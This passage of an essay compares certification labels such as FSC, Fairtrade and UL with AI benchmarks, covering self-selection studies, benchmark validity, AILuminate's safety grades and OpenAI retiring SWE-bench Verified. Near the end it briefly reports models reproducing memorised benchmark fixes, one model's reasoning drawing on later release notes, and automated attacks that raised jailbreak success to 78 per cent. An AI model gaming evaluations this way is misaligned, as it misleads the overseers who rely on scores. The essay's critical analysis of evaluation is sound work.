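| Fair Trade USA | None | Any crop | 20% | Only for four products |
| Fairtrade America | Half the assembly and 4 of 11 board seats at its parent body | Some crops, but not coffee or cocoa | 20% | Yes |
| Fair for Life | None | Any crop | 80% | Yes |
| Small Producer Symbol | Full ownership | None | 50% | Yes |

The rivals that followed the FSC in forestry were generally less demanding than the original, but the newer labels in American fair trade were stricter than the established one in many respects. Jaffee and Howard attribute this to TransFair's long monopoly, during which the standard weakened. Strictness did not bring the newer labels sales, however, and the Small Producer Symbol had nine licensed companies at the time, while Fair Trade USA kept Starbucks, Green Mountain and Dole.

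### Telling dilution from extension

A standard that never changes may exclude people for no good reason, so a certifier needs some way to extend it without weakening it. The motives for a change are hard to establish, but it is easier to find out which requirement changed, who asked for the change, who lost by it, and whether buyers could tell from the mark.

By these criteria, the original proposal for mixed products was dilution. It would have lowered the amount of certified material required for the full mark. Manufacturers would have gained, and farmers who grew the omitted ingredients would have lost sales. The mark would have looked the same on a bar with 25 per cent certified content as on one with 100 per cent.

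It is less clear whether certifying coffee from plantations diluted the standard. Fair Trade USA kept the minimum price and the premium but dropped the requirement of a democratic cooperative. It instead required a committee of workers and managers to decide how to spend the premium, which gives a picker less power than a farmer has in a cooperative. Large roasters wanted the change, but so did at least one prominent union leader. The cooperatives' losses were a prediction, though a reasonable one given how much coffee they could not sell on fair trade terms.

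Fair Trade USA's most serious failure here was not telling buyers which coffee came from plantations. Whole Foods sold the Brazilian estate's coffee under the same seal as coffee from cooperatives, so shoppers could not tell the two apart, whether they wanted to support small farmers or hired workers. A separate mark for plantation coffee would have met much of the objection without weakening the case for helping hired workers. Fair Trade USA could then have called the change an extension of the standard with some justification.

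Fairtrade International has also sometimes weakened its standard in ways that hurt farmers, without changing its mark. Doherty and Davies report that in December 2008 it suspended the requirements for traceability and advance payment in several commodities. That year it also reduced the premium on tea to make Fairtrade tea more competitive.

By contrast, the organisation's later reform of its rules for hired workers made them stricter. In 2010 Fairtrade International set up an advisory council with six representatives of development and labour groups, three from trade unions and one from the supermarket chain Sainsbury's. Raynolds reports that the board unanimously adopted the resulting strategy in 2012. New standards in 2014 strengthened workers' right to organise, required progress towards a living wage, and gave workers a majority on the committees that spend the premium, with managers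 as non-voting members. Buyers could not learn of this change from the mark either, but they had little to complain about because they were getting more than before. Such rules may or may not raise wages in practice.

### From an outside label to a company programme

A company can also leave an outside label that it finds inconvenient. Doherty and Davies noted in 2012 that Kraft, which then owned Cadbury, had chosen Rainforest Alliance certification over Fairtrade for its Dime bar. Mondelez took over Cadbury when Kraft split up later that year. In 2016 Mondelez announced that it would move Cadbury chocolate from Fairtrade certification to its own programme, Cocoa Life. The Fairtrade Foundation, the British member of Fairtrade International, agreed to stay on as a partner.

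In May 2017 Sainsbury's, the world's biggest seller of Fairtrade products, announced that its Red Label and Gold Label teas would instead carry its own label, "Fairly Traded". The Fair Trade Advocacy Office's *Farmers are clear* put the number of small farmers affected at more than 229,000. The main dispute was over who would control the premium. Fairtrade producers received the money and decided how to spend it, but under the new scheme the Sainsbury's Foundation would hold it and, according to Co-op News, farmers would have to apply for grants.

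Sainsbury's told Reuters Events that it wanted to use the money more strategically, for example to help farmers deal with climate change. edie reported that it also promised independent audits and an advisory body of charities, academic institutions and NGOs. These are real safeguards, and a retailer may know more about climate risks across a region than one farmers' group does. But the advisory body could not decide how to spend the money, as the farmers already could. According to The Grocer, African tea producers wrote in an open letter, "We work for, own our product and own our premium."

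Strictly, this was not dilution, because the label changed its name, but the new name differed from the old one by only a few letters. According to ASA's *J Sainsbury plc*, the company defended itself to the British advertising regulator by pointing out that many registered marks combined the words "fair" and "trade". That is a reasonable legal point, but a shopper who had bought Fairtrade tea for years could easily have missed the change.

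A company programme also removes the outside certifier, a check that even TransFair provided. Starbucks could press TransFair to relax a rule, but TransFair could in principle refuse. Sainsbury's wrote the rules for "Fairly Traded" tea, bought the tea and held the farmers' money, so a farmer who objected to a rule had to complain to the buyer.

Company programmes have had mixed success since then. The Grocer's *Sainsbury's fairly traded tea* reports that Sainsbury's has abandoned its scheme, which Oxfam, Christian Aid and other charities had criticised. Mondelez has kept Cocoa Life and in 2022 committed funding to it until 2030. In September 2026 Lidl launched an own-brand tea, Way To Go!, which Retail Times' *Lidl makes UK retail first on living income for Kenyan tea farmers* (2026) describes as a first for a British retailer. Lidl timed the launch for Fairtrade Fortnight, the Fairtrade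 Foundation's promotional campaign, so it evidently still saw some value in being associated with the outside label.

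## Whether certified forests and farms perform better

Comparing certified forests or farms with uncertified ones is a misleading test of a label if the two groups differed before certification, as they usually did. A well-run forest has to change little to qualify, so its owner has more reason to apply. In Mexico, early promoters of FSC certification concentrated on forests that were already in good order. Finding those forests in good condition ten years later would not show whether certification had helped.

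### How researchers correct for self-selection

A simple comparison of certified and uncertified forests can overstate the effect of certification. Suppose a certified forest loses 1 hectare in every 1,000 each year and an uncertified one loses 5. If they were already losing trees at those rates before the first was certified, certification did not cause the 4-hectare difference.

One remedy is matching, in which researchers compare certified forests only with uncertified ones that are similar in size, altitude, distance from a city and anything else that affects clearing. They can match only on recorded qualities, which don't include the competence of forest managers.

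Panel data, which follow the same sites over many years, help with this problem. If a forest has always had a good manager, comparing it with its own past removes the manager's influence. Researchers then subtract the change in similar uncertified forests over the same period. If annual losses fall from 3 hectares per 1,000 to 2 in the certified forest, and from 4 to 3 in the uncertified ones, the estimated effect is zero, because both improved by the same amount. The method can still go wrong if a new manager introduces both the certificate and better patrols.

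When there are no earlier records, researchers can pair each certified site with an uncertified neighbour on similar land and measure both at the same time. This controls for geography, but not for the reasons one company sought a certificate and its neighbour did not.

For *The Effects of Fair Trade Certification*, Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn (2022) interviewed coffee cooperatives in Costa Rica and most often heard that producers turned to fair trade if they had trouble selling their coffee otherwise. Because of this self-selection, a simple comparison there could make certification look worse than it is, rather than better.

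### Tree cover in Mexico

Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018), in *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?*, combined matching with panel data and detected no effect of FSC certification on deforestation in Mexico. Blackman and colleagues' 2015 working paper, which details the method, used satellite images from 2001 to 2012 to measure clearing on 3,010 forest properties, 64 of which were FSC-certified at some point. The certified properties were on average almost six times as large as the others and were far more likely to belong to communities. After matching, 205 properties remained.

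The certified forests lost slightly more trees than expected. The main estimates amount to an increase of 18 to 33 per cent over the average rate of clearing, but differences this large could easily be due to chance, and the margins of error also allow for a reduction of about a quarter. The study is therefore good evidence against certification having a dramatic effect, but much weaker evidence against a modest one.

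In their working paper, Blackman and colleagues also looked for effects that an average might hide. Owners might have improved their forests before the first audit to pass it, so the researchers tested the two years before certification separately. They also tested individual years after certification, and northern and southern Mexico separately. They found no reliable effect in any of these tests.

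There was little clearing to prevent, since the average property lost about a tenth of 1 per cent of its area each year, or less than 4 hectares out of some 3,600. The auditors also seldom asked for much. In *Does Forest Certification in Developing Countries Have Environmental Benefits?*, Blackman, Raimondi and Cubbage (2014) reviewed 1,162 of the corrections that auditors had demanded from 35 certified Mexican forests. Most concerned minor procedural points, and the corrections dealt more with social, economic and legal matters than with the environment. This could mean that the forests were already in good shape or that the auditors were lenient, and we can't tell which from the corrections alone.

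The working paper found six earlier quantitative studies that tried to correct for self-selection, and five had results broadly similar to the Mexican one. For example, certification did not reduce deforestation in Peru or Cameroon, or violations of Swedish rules on valuable habitats. The exception was a study of Indonesian Borneo, where FSC certification reduced deforestation but left more holes in the remaining forest. Studies that ignored self-selection tended to be more favourable, as one would expect if better-managed forests are more likely to be certified. However, many of these studies were also from the United States, where certification may work better.

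### Mammals in Gabon and the Republic of Congo

The most favourable result for FSC concerns animals. In *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues (2024) paired seven FSC-certified logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo with seven uncertified ones nearby. They chose areas at similar altitudes and similar distances from roads, rivers, villages and protected areas. In each concession they set up 28 to 36 motion-sensor cameras, one kilometre apart, usually for two or three months. They ran the cameras in both concessions of a pair at the same time so that the seasons could not distort the comparison.

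The cameras took nearly 1.3 million photographs and recorded 55 species. Mammals passed the cameras 1.5 times as often in the certified concessions. The difference came from larger animals:

| Animals | Encounter rate in certified concessions, relative to uncertified ones |
|---|---|
| Over 100 kg | 2.7 times |
| 30 to 100 kg | 2.5 times |
| 10 to 30 kg | 3.5 times |
| Under 10 kg | No difference |
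| Forest elephants | 2.5 times |

Hunting probably explains much of this. Logging roads let hunters into hard-to-reach forests, and hunters prefer large animals, which also breed slowly. FSC-certified companies close old roads, ban the transport of wild meat, provide workers with other meat and send out rangers. The researchers found fewer cartridges, snares and hunting camps in the certified concessions. If certified companies had simply chosen richer forest, small animals should also have been more common there, but the cameras did not record more of them.

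Self-selection remains a problem. The study has no photographs from before certification, so a company that already kept hunters out could have produced the same result without FSC. The sample was also small, with fourteen concessions belonging to eleven companies. Zwerts and colleagues tried to include every company in the region that held an FSC certificate during the study, but one refused them access. They also acknowledge that animals that walk further are photographed more often, so the results reflect movement as well as numbers. Animals that hunters have scared might behave differently in front of a camera, but the team checked for signs of this and found none.

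According to Utrecht University's *FSC-certification of tropical forests proves beneficial for gorillas and elephants*, the World Wide Fund for Nature (WWF) and the Wildlife Conservation Society backed the research. WWF helped create demand for FSC wood in the 1990s and would presumably welcome a favourable result. But the study's full methods and data are public, so a sceptic can check them.

The African and Mexican findings are compatible because the first concern mammals and the second concern forest clearing. Companies in Gabon and Congo log selectively, leaving most of the canopy standing, so a forest can lose its large animals with little change in the tree cover that satellites record. In Mexico the certificate holders were mainly communities that already cleared little land, whereas in Africa they were companies that could close roads and send staff on patrol. FSC may therefore protect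 wildlife from hunters without having much effect on clearing. However, the Mexican study controlled better for self-selection, and a study that followed African concessions from before certification might find a smaller benefit for mammals.

### Who gained from fair trade coffee in Costa Rica

Fair trade's minimum price gives researchers a way to test whether certification raises farmers' incomes. The minimum is worth a lot to farmers when the world price is low and nothing when the world price is above it. If certification does raise incomes, certified producers should do better than others mainly in years of low prices, whereas a cooperative's good management would probably help it in every year.

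Dragusanu and colleagues applied this test to all 329 coffee mills that operated in Costa Rica between 1999 and 2014. When the minimum price was above the market price, certified mills sold their coffee for more and earned more revenue. Certification also made them less likely to close. But for every cent by which the minimum price exceeded the market price, certified mills received only 0.11 cents more on average. This implies that they sold about 11 per cent of their eligible coffee on fair trade terms and the rest at ordinary prices.

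The study then used household surveys to see who got the money, comparing districts with different shares of certified coffee exports from 2001 to 2009. Moving from no certified exports to the average level raised farm owners' incomes by 2.2 per cent and lowered the incomes of people who transported, stored and traded coffee by 2.6 per cent. These intermediaries earned about 40 per cent more than farm owners, so certification narrowed the gap, as the founders of fair trade would have wanted. About a tenth of the farmers' gain came from the intermediaries and the rest from the higher price.

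The study found no detectable gains for pickers and other unskilled workers, who made up 61 per cent of people in the coffee sector. Certification also did not increase school enrolment among the children of farmers or workers, even though Costa Rican cooperatives often spend the premium on schools and scholarships. High-school enrolment fell by about 7 percentage points among intermediaries' children. These are short-run effects, and a school built with premium money could take longer to make a difference.

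### How free entry erodes the premium

A guaranteed price attracts producers, and fair trade has no limit on how much coffee they can certify. de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2015), in *Fair Trade and Free Entry*, argue that new producers will keep joining until certification is no longer worth its cost. Their model comes down to one line:

net gain per certified pound = share sold as fair trade × price advantage − cost of certification

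Suppose buyers want one million pounds of fair trade coffee a year and pay 10 cents a pound above the market price, or $100,000 in all. Cooperatives pay 3 cents for every pound they certify, including coffee they then sell at the market price.

| Coffee certified (pounds) | Share sold as fair trade | Premium per certified pound | Net gain per certified pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100% | 10 cents | 7 cents |
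| 2 million | 50% | 5 cents | 2 cents |
| 3.33 million | 30% | 3 cents | 0 |
| 4 million | 25% | 2.5 cents | −0.5 cents |

When 2 million pounds are certified, a cooperative still gains 2 cents a pound, so others join. At 3.33 million pounds the gain is gone, because the cooperatives together spend as much on certification as the $100,000 that buyers still pay in premiums. This happens even though nobody has cheated and every bag sold as fair trade has earned its full premium.

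When the market price collapses, the price advantage might rise to 60 cents. A cooperative would then gain even if it sold only a tenth of its coffee as fair trade (6 cents minus 3), so more producers have a reason to certify, and the premium is spread most thinly at the time farmers most need it.

De Janvry and colleagues tested the model with records from 1997 to 2009 from a Central American association of about 100 coffee cooperatives. The association sometimes sold part of a single delivery as fair trade and the rest as ordinary coffee, so the researchers could compare prices for beans of the same quality. The association had certified all its coffee but never sold more than 28 per cent of it as fair trade, and the share fell to 13 per cent at the worst point of the coffee crisis in the early 2000s. From 2001 to 2003 the fair trade price was about 60 cents a pound above the market price,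 but the cooperatives gained only about 10 cents for each pound they had certified.

Cooperatives have had to pay for their own certification since 2004. From 2005 to 2009, when market prices were higher, they lost money on it, because the premium came to 1.8 cents per certified pound and certification cost about 3 cents. Over the whole period the average net gain was 2.5 cents a pound, worth roughly $20 to $50 a year to a typical Guatemalan grower. Most cooperatives probably stayed through the years of losses as insurance against another slump. Some independent cooperatives in Guatemala dropped certification after 2006, and all of them gave cost as the main reason.

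These figures come from one association, and they leave out other possible benefits, such as credit and steadier relationships with buyers. But the share sold on fair trade terms is close to the few global estimates available, and the Costa Rican study found an even lower share. In both studies, farmers gained when world prices were low. The results give some support to the cooperatives that opposed certifying coffee plantations, since more certified coffee would leave each producer with a smaller share of the same demand. They also show that certifiers had a poor incentive. Certifiers earned a fee for each certification, so they gained when producers certified coffee they could not sell on fair trade terms.

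### Wages on smallholders' farms

Small farmers are often employers too. Cramer, Johnston and colleagues (2014), in *Fairtrade, Employment and Poverty Reduction in Ethiopia and Uganda*, studied wage workers in coffee, tea and flower production. The team, from SOAS in London, recorded the location of every dwelling in its research areas, including the temporary shelters and shared rooms that official lists tend to leave out. It then questioned 1,700 people away from their workplaces so that employers could not listen in.

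According to Foodservice Footprint's *SOAS report claims Fairtrade fails the poorest workers in Ethiopia and Uganda*, between a third and a half of the adults listed in the smallholder areas had recently worked for wages in agriculture. Average wages were lower in areas with a Fairtrade-certified producer organisation than in areas without one.

This does not establish that Fairtrade lowered wages. In their later journal article, *Fairtrade and Labour Markets in Ethiopia and Uganda*, Cramer, Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that even neighbouring areas differ in soil, climate, roads and other available jobs, and that no area could serve as a perfect control. Some of the uncertified areas also had large commercial farms, which may pay better than smallholders regardless of certification. The evidence supports the article's more limited conclusion that Fairtrade is not an effective way to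 help the poorest rural people. If certification had raised wages a great deal, they would probably not have been lower in the certified areas.

Meemken, Sellare and colleagues (2019) made a closer comparison in *Does Fairtrade benefit farmers and rural labourers in Africa?* They surveyed 50 cocoa cooperatives in Côte d'Ivoire, half of them certified, along with 500 member farmers and 500 workers. Half of the workers were employees of the cooperatives, and half worked on members' farms.

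Fairtrade raised farm households' living standards by 10 to 15 per cent. It made cooperative employees less likely to be poor and raised their annual wages by an estimated 160 per cent, partly because they worked more months of the year. Farm workers, who outnumber cooperative employees by at least 20 to 1, saw no measurable improvement in wages or working conditions, and many did not receive even the legal minimum wage.

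The 160 per cent figure is uncertain because the survey took place at one point in time, so the researchers had to use instrumental variables to correct for self-selection. This method requires a factor that affects wages only through its effect on certification, which is hard to prove. The contrast between cooperative staff and farm workers is more convincing, because the farm workers were employed by members of the same cooperatives. A well-managed cooperative might have paid its own staff more even without Fairtrade, but in that case the certificate deserves less credit and the farm workers are still no better off.

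The difference arises because Fairtrade's auditors inspect each cooperative about once a year but visit only a few of its several hundred farms. They are likely to catch a cooperative that underpays its clerk but will probably miss a farmer who underpays a picker. Closer inspection would cost more, and judging by the coffee figures, certification already uses up much of the premium.

*Effects of Fairtrade on farm household food security and living standards* (Knößlsdorfer, Sellare and Qaim, 2021) found that certified cocoa farmers in Côte d'Ivoire spent more on things other than food. Poor households spent more on housing and clothing, and better-off households spent more on education and transport, but neither group ate noticeably more or better.

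None of the studies in Costa Rica, East Africa and Côte d'Ivoire found that fair trade helped the workers that small farmers hire. This is probably the best-supported finding about fair trade, because the studies used different methods with different weaknesses. Farmers do benefit, but how much depends on the world price and on how much certified coffee or cocoa they can sell.

### Whether listing reduced electrical fires

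The evidence that listing electrical products prevented fires is statistically weak. UL's own history does not compare fires in listed and unlisted products. Such a comparison would have to account for self-selection, because careful manufacturers were more likely to submit their products and careful owners were more likely to buy them. Once local codes and federal workplace rules required tested equipment, there were fewer unlisted products to compare.

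A researcher could instead have compared cities that adopted the National Electrical Code early with those that adopted it late. But cities may also have improved their fire brigades and water supply when they adopted the code, which would make the effects hard to separate.

The indirect evidence for UL's electrical tests is better. A laboratory that runs current through a switch until it overheats observes the hazard directly, while an auditor who reads a forest management plan does not observe the forest. Insurers also risked their own money on the test results when they used UL's lists to set premiums. The tests therefore probably kept some dangerous products out of buildings, but this evidence doesn't show how many fires that prevented.

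Nobody has measured the benefit of listing thousands of sound products. That is unsurprising, since the federal regulator thought it too expensive to measure the risk from just one company's circuit breakers, Federal Pacific's.

### Trust and measured results

Each of these labels won support long before anyone had good evidence of its effects. By 2014 FSC had certified more than 28 million hectares in developing countries, but Blackman and colleagues still wrote that little was known about its effect on deforestation. According to de Janvry and colleagues, worldwide fair trade sales had reached $7 billion by 2011. Careful studies of who benefited were rare at the time. Builders and inspectors relied on UL's mark for most of the twentieth century without any estimate of the fires it prevented.

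Good results now help with publicity. FSC (2024) announced that the African mammal study confirmed its standards were "vital for thriving wildlife in tropical forests". That overstates the findings of the study, which covered 14 concessions in two countries and could not separate the effects of FSC's individual requirements. To its credit, FSC also lists the Mexican study by Blackman and colleagues on its research portal, though shoppers would need some effort to find it.

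Supporters who left a label seldom did so because of its measured average effect. Greenpeace left FSC over inconsistent enforcement, a complaint about performance but one based on particular cases. Sainsbury's dropped Fairtrade tea because it wanted to control how the premium was spent. Sales and membership are only rough signs of public trust, since a shopper may buy a labelled product without thinking about the label. As far as these signs show, trust in the labels has not followed their measured results.

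## How AI benchmarks came to be used as standards

Unlike sellers of certified wood and coffee, AI developers publish measurements, called benchmark scores, with nearly every new product. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Many benchmarks began as research tools and were not intended to guide purchases or safety decisions.

### From research tool to standard

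GSM8K, a typical benchmark, consists of grade-school math problems. The model writes a short answer to each, a program checks whether it exactly matches the stored answer, and the score is the percentage that match. When a task has no single right answer, human graders or a second AI model may judge the response.

A benchmark's creators must decide whether to publish its questions and answers. If they do, anyone can rerun the test and look for mistakes, but the text may end up in the data developers use to train models. A model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. Keeping the questions private reduces this risk, but *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that outsiders then depend on the curator, who alone controls access, updates and scoring.

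Researchers wanted common tests so that they could compare methods, and companies found the same scores useful in advertising. In December 2023 Google's chief executive announced that a Gemini model had scored 90.0 per cent on MMLU, a set of about 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Mark Zuckerberg soon cited Meta's score of about 82 per cent. The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* reported in 2024 that students had collected the questions from free sources online and that, without official tests, the industry was treating several benchmarks as "de facto standards".

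The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told The Markup that a popular benchmark is hard to abandon because people want to compare new models with old ones. So even developers that think a test is poor have a reason to report their scores on it. Such a test has more authority than legitimacy, sometimes even in its creators' view. Rowan Zellers, who led the work on the HellaSwag benchmark, said that "we kind of just made these benchmarks up".

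Benchmark scores now influence decisions as well as advertising. Developers use them to decide what to fund and whether to release a model, according to Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025). OpenAI uses some benchmarks in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. Regulators have begun to rely on benchmarks too. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act calls for risk assessments based on "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks".

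### What a score lacks

Most AI benchmarks have no pass mark, whereas an extension cord either meets its safety standard or fails. A score of 70 per cent shows that a model did better than one that scored 60, but not that it is good enough to use in a hospital or a bank.

Developers also run many of the tests themselves, and a self-reported score resembles a manufacturer's declaration that its own product conforms to a standard. In February 2026, the SWE-bench team tested current models on its coding benchmark. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed the results because the labs had not reported them.

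Wohnig and colleagues complain that AI tests lack the proctors, identity checks and appeals of important human exams. They are promoting their own alternative, PeerBench, which gives them some incentive to make existing tests look bad, but the comparison with certification supports their criticism. Most benchmarks also have nothing like UL's factory visits, so a developer can usually change a model after publishing its score without having to retest it.

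Developers generally have no duty to report a bad benchmark result. A manufacturer whose cord fails certification can also keep quiet, but an inspector can see that the cord lacks the mark. If a developer's announcement omits a benchmark, the reader cannot tell whether the model did badly on it or was never tested on it.

### The scores that developers choose to show

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) studied these choices in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*. They picked 11 prominent developers, seven from the United States and Europe and four from China, partly by their rank on the Arena leaderboard, where users vote on models' answers. They read the announcements of all 139 models these developers released in 2025 and recorded every benchmark mentioned, 231 in total.

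The developers' choices overlapped little. Of the benchmarks, 63.2 per cent were used by only one developer, and 38.5 per cent appeared in the announcement of just one model. The most common, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8 per cent of the announcements, the tenth most common in about a quarter, and the fifteenth in 16 per cent. Some variety is to be expected, because the sample included models for images, audio and video as well as text. But a buyer comparing two chatbots may find few benchmarks with scores for both.

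Developers also described the same test differently. The LiveCodeBench paper presents its benchmark as a test of coding, but only 53.7 per cent of the announcements that used it described it that way. Others listed it under reasoning or agent use, and xAI at one point presented it as a measure of "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

The study covers only one year, so it is weaker evidence of how long the choices last. About 72 per cent of the benchmarks had come out in the previous three years, which suggests quick turnover. Over 2025, developers highlighted fewer tests of mathematics and coding and more tests of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Baack and colleagues treat SWE-bench Verified as the most widely adopted new test of 2025, though OpenAI had published it in August 2024.

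None of the 231 benchmarks concerned bias, potential harms or safety, which indicates the results developers wanted the public to notice. They may still have tested for these, since they usually put such results in model cards, technical documents that the study left out.

### Who writes and pays for the tests

Industry employed 43.9 per cent of the benchmarks' authors, universities 39.0 per cent and governments 0.4 per cent. For benchmarks published in 2025, industry's share was 49.3 per cent and universities' was 33.0 per cent. Developers had fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores, and OpenAI highlighted ten of its own.

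| Benchmark | What it tests | Who wrote and funded it |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Academics, mainly at New York University |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which sells data to AI developers; academics supplied questions |
| GDPval | Tasks from professional jobs | OpenAI, with experts from those professions |
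| HealthBench | Answers to health questions | OpenAI, with physicians |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Whether a software project would accept the AI's code | Cognition, which sells AI coding tools |
| AILuminate | Whether chatbots resist harmful requests | MLCommons, an industry consortium, with money from technology companies and help from a foundation owned by a Singapore government agency |

Good tests have become expensive, which helps explain why companies write so many. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for the first version of FrontierCode, spending over 40 hours on each. The tasks were for software projects the developers maintained, so they knew what good code for those projects looked like. Few university groups could pay for that much work. AI companies also fund tests that others write, as OpenAI did with the mathematics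 benchmark FrontierMath.

### Whether a score measures what its name says

A benchmark is valid if its score is good evidence of the quality it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) distinguishes the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure, the task it sets, and the metric used to score the answers. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving school maths problems, and the metric is the number of answers that exactly match the reference answers. A high score is evidence of reasoning only if the problems require it and the metric doesn't reject good answers.

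Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 per cent of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so readers often cannot tell whether one model's lead over another is due to chance. Just over half of the benchmarks included some evidence that they were valid.

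Choosing questions for convenience can also make a benchmark misleading. The AIME mathematics exam bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to handle. Bean and colleagues note that good results on it would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Scoring rules can also mark correct answers wrong. One benchmark's scoring program rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00" because the stored answer was "$5". Stanford HAI reports that when researchers corrected a flawed benchmark, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place.

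According to Wohnig and colleagues, the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that five chosen models had all failed. This made the exam hard, as intended, but it also made the first scores a poor guide to how those five models compared with newer ones. Suppose models A and B can each answer 50 of 100 questions, and B can answer 25 of the 50 that A gets wrong. A test made only of A's failures would give A zero and B 50 per cent, although the two models are equally good.

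The exam also contained errors. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse found that published research directly conflicted with the answers to about 29 per cent of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60 per cent of the exam's mentions in the announcements that Baack and colleagues collected came after that review. The criticism evidently didn't stop developers from using the exam, though it may have deterred some. The organisers have since issued a refined version.

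Safety benchmarks also had a validity problem. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on safety tests with their general capability and found that many safety scores rose with capability. A test of truthfulness, for example, may mostly reward knowing more facts, so a larger model scores higher without being more honest. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting such gains as progress in safety.

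Later work found that a model can also appear safe because it is less capable. In a pilot test of models that read images, MLCommons researchers saw some openly available systems avoid unsafe answers only because they had misinterpreted the request. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) calls such systems "safe by accident". A more capable version might interpret the request correctly and comply, so a weak model's good safety score does not guarantee that its successor will be safe.

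### AILuminate and the idea of a safety grade

MLCommons has come closer than most to turning a benchmark into a product standard. Its AILuminate test covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Developers can practise on 12,000 public prompts, and the official test uses another 12,000 that MLCommons keeps private. MLCommons uses a group of AI models to classify whether each response breaks the rules, and people check a small share of the results.

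The system then receives one of five grades. According to MLCommons, most of these depend on a comparison with a reference system. If the reference system gave 240 bad responses to the 12,000 prompts, the grades would work out like this:

| Grade | Rule | Bad responses in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of responses | Fewer than 12 |
| Very Good | Under half the reference system's number | Fewer than 120 |
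| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times that number | 120 to 360 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times | More than 360 |
| Poor | More than 3 times | More than 720 |

"Good" therefore means roughly as safe as the reference system, and nobody has shown that this is safe enough for a particular use. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the margin of error can also span more than one grade, mainly because the AI judges make mistakes. The judges tend to be too strict, which is better in a safety test than being too lenient.

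The first version tested single prompts in English, not long conversations or attacks by experts. In a related study, a company raised the success rate of its attacks from 8 to 78 per cent by automatically refining them in fewer than five steps. A high grade is therefore weak evidence of how well a system would resist a determined attacker.

Unlike most benchmarks, MLCommons's AILuminate has rules against misuse. A developer may not train its system simply to refuse the tested topics, and the system it advertises must be the one that was tested. MLCommons can check compliance by technical means and ask for periodic declarations. It can publicly correct a false claim, restrict the use of its trademarks or ban a system permanently. UL controlled manufacturers in a similar way through its supply of labels, but insurers and inspectors looked for those labels. A ban from AILuminate will hurt a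 developer only if buyers care about the grade.

Anyone could join the working group that wrote the test, and the group decided by consensus. But it held no public comment period, which ANSI's rules would have required. MLCommons names Google, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Qualcomm as the initial funders, and sponsors could choose to have their systems included in the first results. One of the group's three chairs is an engineer at Google, whose models the group grades. UL Research Institutes, which grew out of Merrill's laboratory, employed one of the main authors.

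*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that while members of the project were building a trial version of the benchmark in 2024, they listed the ways its grades might give a false sense of safety, and then tried to fix them.

In February 2026 MLCommons announced plans for a risk label that non-specialists could use when buying AI systems (MLCommons, 2026). The organization also plans to offer developers practice tests and official ones. It would therefore write the standard, help firms prepare for the test and certify the result, much as UL did in its early years. The backers include KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. None of these four is an insurer that would have to pay claims if a well-rated system did harm, so the plan lacks the incentive for accurate testing that UL's first sponsors had.

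### OpenAI retires a test it had refined

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before programmers fixed the bug, and must change the code without seeing the tests used to check the result. It passes if those tests show that the bug is gone and nothing else has broken.

Some of the problems in SWE-bench were unfair, so OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each. It published the best 500 in August 2024 as SWE-benchVerified. Other developers adopted the set and routinely reported results on it in their announcements.

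By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4 per cent of these had serious flaws. In one case the tests required a function name that the problem description did not mention.

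About 82 of the 500 problems were flawed. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score just under 84 per cent, so the best models were already close to the limit of what the test could fairly measure.

Models had also been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models could each reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning drew on the project's later release notes. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended that others stop too.

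OpenAI deserves credit for publishing evidence against a test it had helped to create, though it did so only once the test was no longer very informative. But it could not withdraw the benchmark as UL could withdraw a label, so other developers remained free to cite their scores. The research group Epoch AI still lists the test but now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended a successor by other authors, SWE-bench Pro, which soon failed as well. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and retracted the recommendation. Some tests rejected correct solutions, while others passed incomplete ones.

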